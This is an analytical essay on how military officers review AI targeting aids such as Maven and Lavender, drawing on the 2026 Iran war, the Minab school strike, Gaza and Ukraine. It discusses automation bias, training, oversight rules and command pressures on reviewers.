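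One scheme does include extra training sessions after major software releases. It appears in a document on a private website titled U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Annual Training Schedule* (2026), which is marked as an unofficial draft. It is unclear whether the command wrote or adopted it. The document also sets out a one-day course for Maven users and a yearly refresher in 30-minute blocks. The sessions after releases are meant to familiarise users with new features, but supervisors also need to know about new errors, which a model can acquire without any visible change to the screen.

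In a better refresher, the people who test the model would first run the old and new versions on the same cases and pick out those where the answers differ. Officers would then spend perhaps half an hour on ten of these cases, including some that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, so that they also learn where they no longer need to distrust the model. The 2026 defence act requires a Pentagon team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models, which could eventually supply the cases. Until officers have done the refresher, a commander could require a second source for the kinds of target on which the two versions disagree.

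### What a curriculum can prove

Course catalogues show which subjects a school offers, completion records show who took them, and final projects show what students could build at the time. None of these shows whether a student would notice a false track, either just after the course or a year later.

Written tests can miss this too, because someone can know a rule about reviewing AI output and still review it carelessly. One question for AI engineers, in the same set of unofficial drafts (U.S. Army Europe and Africa, 2026), is about what a particular Maven workflow enforces. The right answer is apparently that an authorised person must review all AI output before it reaches users.

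Schools do study their own teaching. The U.S. Army says the staff college's quality office now uses AI to analyse surveys and students' work much faster. Surveys can show that a lesson was confusing, but students are poor judges of whether they will catch an error they have not yet met. The West Point experiment came closer to testing this because it measured what cadets did, but it could not show that their courses accounted for the results.

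Congress may order some of the missing measurements. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced in June, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects essential military skills. Researchers would measure people's performance before they use AI, while they use it routinely and after it is taken away, and how long they take to recover lost skills. The Pentagon would also have to assess whether its certification standards prepare people to work when AI is unavailable or under attack. A first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, and the results of long-term studies within three years. Senator Kelly's office (2026) announced that key parts of the bill had gone into the 2027 defence authorisation bill.

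These would be much better data than any catalogue contains, but they might cover only outages. The bill's definition of degraded operations includes an aid that an enemy has compromised, but the tests it requires compare people with and without AI, which researchers could do by switching the aid off. To learn whether officers can supervise an aid under attack, researchers would also have to leave it running and feed it false data.

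## Wartime use and the rules on human oversight

Combat puts officers and their decision aids under pressures that no course can reproduce. Evidence about supervision in combat is poor, however, because armed forces rarely publish how long reviewers had to assess a target, what they looked at or how often they rejected one. The wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine provide partial evidence.

### Maven in the war with Iran

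The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

The time available to check each of the thousand targets on the first day's list depended on how many people shared the work. Twenty people working 12 hours each would have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred would have had 72 minutes. The number of reviewers does not appear to be public, so the overall rate of one target every 86 seconds is not enough to show that the checks were hurried.

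Staff had also chosen many of the targets long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the United States normally handles such "deliberate" targets. Central Command keeps a list built up over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck that each target is legitimate. If something seems odd, they usually ask for a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images. At present the military uses AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, which allow far less time.

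Under this procedure, reviewers use the software's most helpful check only after they become suspicious. A reviewer who sees nothing odd in an out-of-date file will not ask for the comparison that would have shown it was out of date.

Reviewers also had reason to be wary of the software's labels. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with an overall 84% for human analysts (Air Force Times, 2026). Newer models may do much better. Officers still need the separate figure for bad conditions, because the average would make the label on an object seen through cloud look twice as reliable as it was.

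### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170.

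The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school, but human analysts missed this information or failed to add it to the targeting database, according to Albergotti's sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

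Accounts differ on AI's role. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined AI models and other software but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). In November, O'Connor cited media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Both accounts could be right. Analysts may have let the record go out of date, and reviewers may then have trusted it too readily because the software presented it.

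The strike on the school in Minab is evidence of a failed review, but no published inquiry has established that an AI error caused it. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation began in March (OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026)). Investigators from outside Central Command sent it their findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (KEYT, 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November.

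There is also no sign that Iran deceived anyone, but the case is still relevant to deception because an outdated record and a false one look the same to the officer reading them. Checking the target against the military database would not have helped, because the database was wrong. A current photograph or an internet search might have revealed the error.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases.

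The new flags are a sensible answer to Minab because they don't depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious. But they could create errors of omission if reviewers start to assume that somebody has checked any target without a flag, so training should include unflagged schools.

### Israeli systems in Gaza

Israel has used several decision aids in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) quickly generates lists of targets and colour-codes the estimated collateral damage, according to a Modern War Institute article by Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist. Lavender helps officers search large databases of suspected fighters.

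The dispute over Lavender is about how carefully officers checked its output. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person it had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Israel's military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence rather than a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

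Kahn and colleagues side mostly with the second version. They consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But they make this comment in a footnote to a paper about West Point cadets and do not set out the evidence in detail.

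The two versions may be partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination and an exhausted officer can still spend 20 seconds on it, and practice can differ between units and from month to month. No published official inquiry appears to settle the matter. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to the organisation's research on Israel's automated tools in Gaza and notes that only some of them use AI.

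The versions have different implications for training. If reviewers had only 20 seconds, they needed more time. If commanders had set a low standard of confidence, only they could have fixed the problem. More time might have changed little, because a reviewer could examine the evidence for an hour and correctly conclude that it met the standard.

### Ukraine: camouflage and jamming

Ukrainian headquarters use software such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine reports from battlefield sensors and recommend how to act on them. Little is public about how long officers have to review a recommendation, what they check or how often they reject one. No official inquiry into how officers supervise the software appears to have been published.

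Evidence from Ukraine suggests that people supervising automatic targeting have a lot to check. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker interviewed for an Air Force Times article, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. An officer who relied on such a system to search a wood would miss most of the targets there.

Jamming can leave officers in a headquarters supervising with out-of-date position data. At the front, it often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones can then follow a target the pilot has already selected and finish the attack alone. Without the link, the pilot cannot review the attack or stop it, even if the target raises a white flag in the last few seconds.

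In this last phase the drone is a weapon and no longer a decision aid, so different rules apply to it.

### Rules for weapons and rules for decision aids

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

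Maven recommends targets and passes on orders but does not fire, so the directive does not cover most of what its users do. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill proposed extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

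The main rules for American officers using decision aids come from the general law of war, which requires them to take feasible steps to verify a target. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in the steps leading to a strike (ABC17 News, 2026).

| Text | Applies to | What it asks of the people involved | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
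| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Weapons | Appropriate levels of human judgement | 2023 version; extension to planning proposed in June 2026 |
| UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons | Weapons | Measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias | Provisional text, May 2025 |
| Political Declaration on military AI | All military AI, including decision aids | Training for people who use AI or approve its use | Not binding; nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024 |
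| British AI policy | Defence AI, with a passage on weapons | Human involvement suited to the context | Published in 2022 |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | All military AI | Clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch a system off | Adopted in 2021 |

The Political Declaration comes closest to describing the officer's job. Under its training clause, states should make sure that people who use or approve the use of military AI understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause applies to commanders as well as analysts because it includes those who approve the use of AI.

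The clause lets each state decide what counts as enough training. A country could claim to comply by either giving everyone a short online course or testing whether officers reject false targets. None of the five texts sets a minimum review time, lists what a reviewer must look at, or requires proof that reviewers catch mistakes. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, since a crew facing a missile cannot follow the same timetable as staff choosing a bridge to bomb next week. But an army could set its own standards for each kind of decision.

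The texts also give little guidance on when to stop using an aid. NATO's principle covers systems that behave in unintended ways, but a system working normally on bad data might not appear to do so. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon needs a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. But a complete pause would also take away an aid that is working well elsewhere, perhaps in the middle of a battle. A narrower rule could suspend the aid's use only for the kind of target involved. After Minab, for example, it might have required a new image of every fixed site whose file was more than a year old.

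### Whether a person in the loop is enough

American officials respond to concerns about AI by saying that humans remain in charge. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told senators in the spring. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, so mistakes will follow.

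Lauren Kahn, the lead author of the West Point study, accepts part of the criticism but defends the use of AI. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she writes that putting a person in front of a machine gives "a false sense of security". Sometimes the person makes things worse. F/A-18 pilots, who remain responsible for the aircraft, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they do.

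Kahn proposes preparing the whole organisation. Armed forces can test their software, write procedures and train their users more thoroughly than most companies can. They also have decades of experience with highly automated systems.

The catapult is a good example of justified trust, but it is much easier to test than a target list. Engineers can launch the same aircraft many times and measure the result, and no enemy changes the physics between launches. A targeting aid has to deal with a building whose use has changed, or with an opponent who wants the building's use to appear changed. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how the aid will perform in the next case.

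Kahn and the critics disagree more about whether armed forces will do the work needed to make a nominal check effective than about the value of a nominal check itself. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. An official at Anthropic told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not know how the military was using it. The article also reported little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users' judgement, although experiments on "cognitive surrender" had given it reason to. These accounts come from one supplier and a few former officials, so they do not prove that the military did no testing of its own.

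Kahn also hopes that AI will take over technical work and free people for larger questions, such as whether a strike is lawful. It could, but the commander decides how to use the time saved. Suppose preparing a target by hand takes an hour, and an aid cuts that to 5 minutes. In a ten-hour shift, an officer could still handle ten targets and spend 55 minutes checking each one. With the same software and training, the officer could instead handle 60 targets and spend 5 minutes checking each one.

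It is also unclear whether AI has so far made strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of AI's early use in Somalia, finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm and reports that harm rose after its introduction. This does not show that the software caused the rise, because commanders may also have changed how often they struck or which risks they accepted. But it is a reason not to assume that people using an aid must be more careful than people working alone.

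Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. Checking afterwards would also give reviewers the feedback they need in order to learn.

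### How orders defeat a well-trained officer

A former senior official who worked on combat AI told Defense One that about two weeks into any conflict, commanders have gone through their prepared target list and start asking how fast the staff can generate more. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington in July that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Later nominations are likely to have had less preparation, and they arrive when the officers reviewing them are tired.

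There is no public evidence that Central Command set a daily quota, but a hypothetical example shows how one could increase wrong strikes. Suppose an aid nominates 100 targets a day, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. A good officer rejects 16 of the unsound targets and, by mistake, 4 of the sound ones. That leaves 80 approvals, 4 of them wrong. If the commander then orders 90 strikes a day, the officer has to approve 10 of the 20 rejected targets. If the officer can't tell which of those are better, about 8 of the 10 will be unsound. The number of wrong strikes triples to about 12, although the officer is as skilled as before.

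This officer needs the right to send up 80 targets and say that there are no more good ones. More training in spotting errors would help little.

An order can have this effect without mentioning numbers. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security officials describe how the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. In 2025 it also ended a programme to reduce civilian harm, which had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Some of the officials think the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, though this is an informed opinion and not a measurement. As a result of these changes, a reviewing officer with a doubt about a building has fewer specialists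 to ask, and a more junior commander may now make the decision.

Automation can also make a team talk less. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often and talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists. A commander who wants to hear doubts may therefore have to ask for them, for instance by having each reviewer state the weakest piece of evidence before a strike.

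### Who answers for a wrong override

Hay points out that a commander who rejects an AI's recommendation and is wrong may look negligent or reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. If officers believe this, agreeing with the aid is safer for their careers even when they think it is mistaken.

Officers also face pressure to override an aid that recommends a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same results. Overriding the aid means holding fire, so on this evidence, an officer who wrongly spares a rocket launcher might get less blame than one who wrongly hits a school. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the headquarters. Where superiors count strikes, they will notice a refused target the same day but may not learn about a mistaken strike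 for weeks.

In law, the commander remains responsible for a strike whether or not software recommended it. It is less clear what happens to an officer whose override proves wrong, because this is mostly a matter of discipline and promotion. Suppose an officer holds fire because the only image of a supposed launcher is two days old, but the launcher is real and kills three soldiers an hour later. The override was wrong in hindsight but may have been right given the evidence. The Patriot tactical director's decisions may also have been right given the evidence, though the Army's board recommended a reprimand.

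Kahn expects armed forces to write rules assigning responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do for ships that run aground. Rules for decision aids should require investigators to judge an override by what the officer knew, how much time the officer had and what the consequences of checking again would have been. Investigators should apply the same test to an officer who accepted a bad recommendation. If only overrides lead to an investigation, officers will learn to accept the aid's recommendations.

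The inquiry should also examine the orders. A commander who allowed five minutes for a check that takes 20, or demanded 90 targets when the staff had found 80, has already made part of the decision. So has an official who bought an aid without testing it on out-of-date files. The reviewing officer would still be responsible for not opening a current image that was one click away, unless there was no time to open it.
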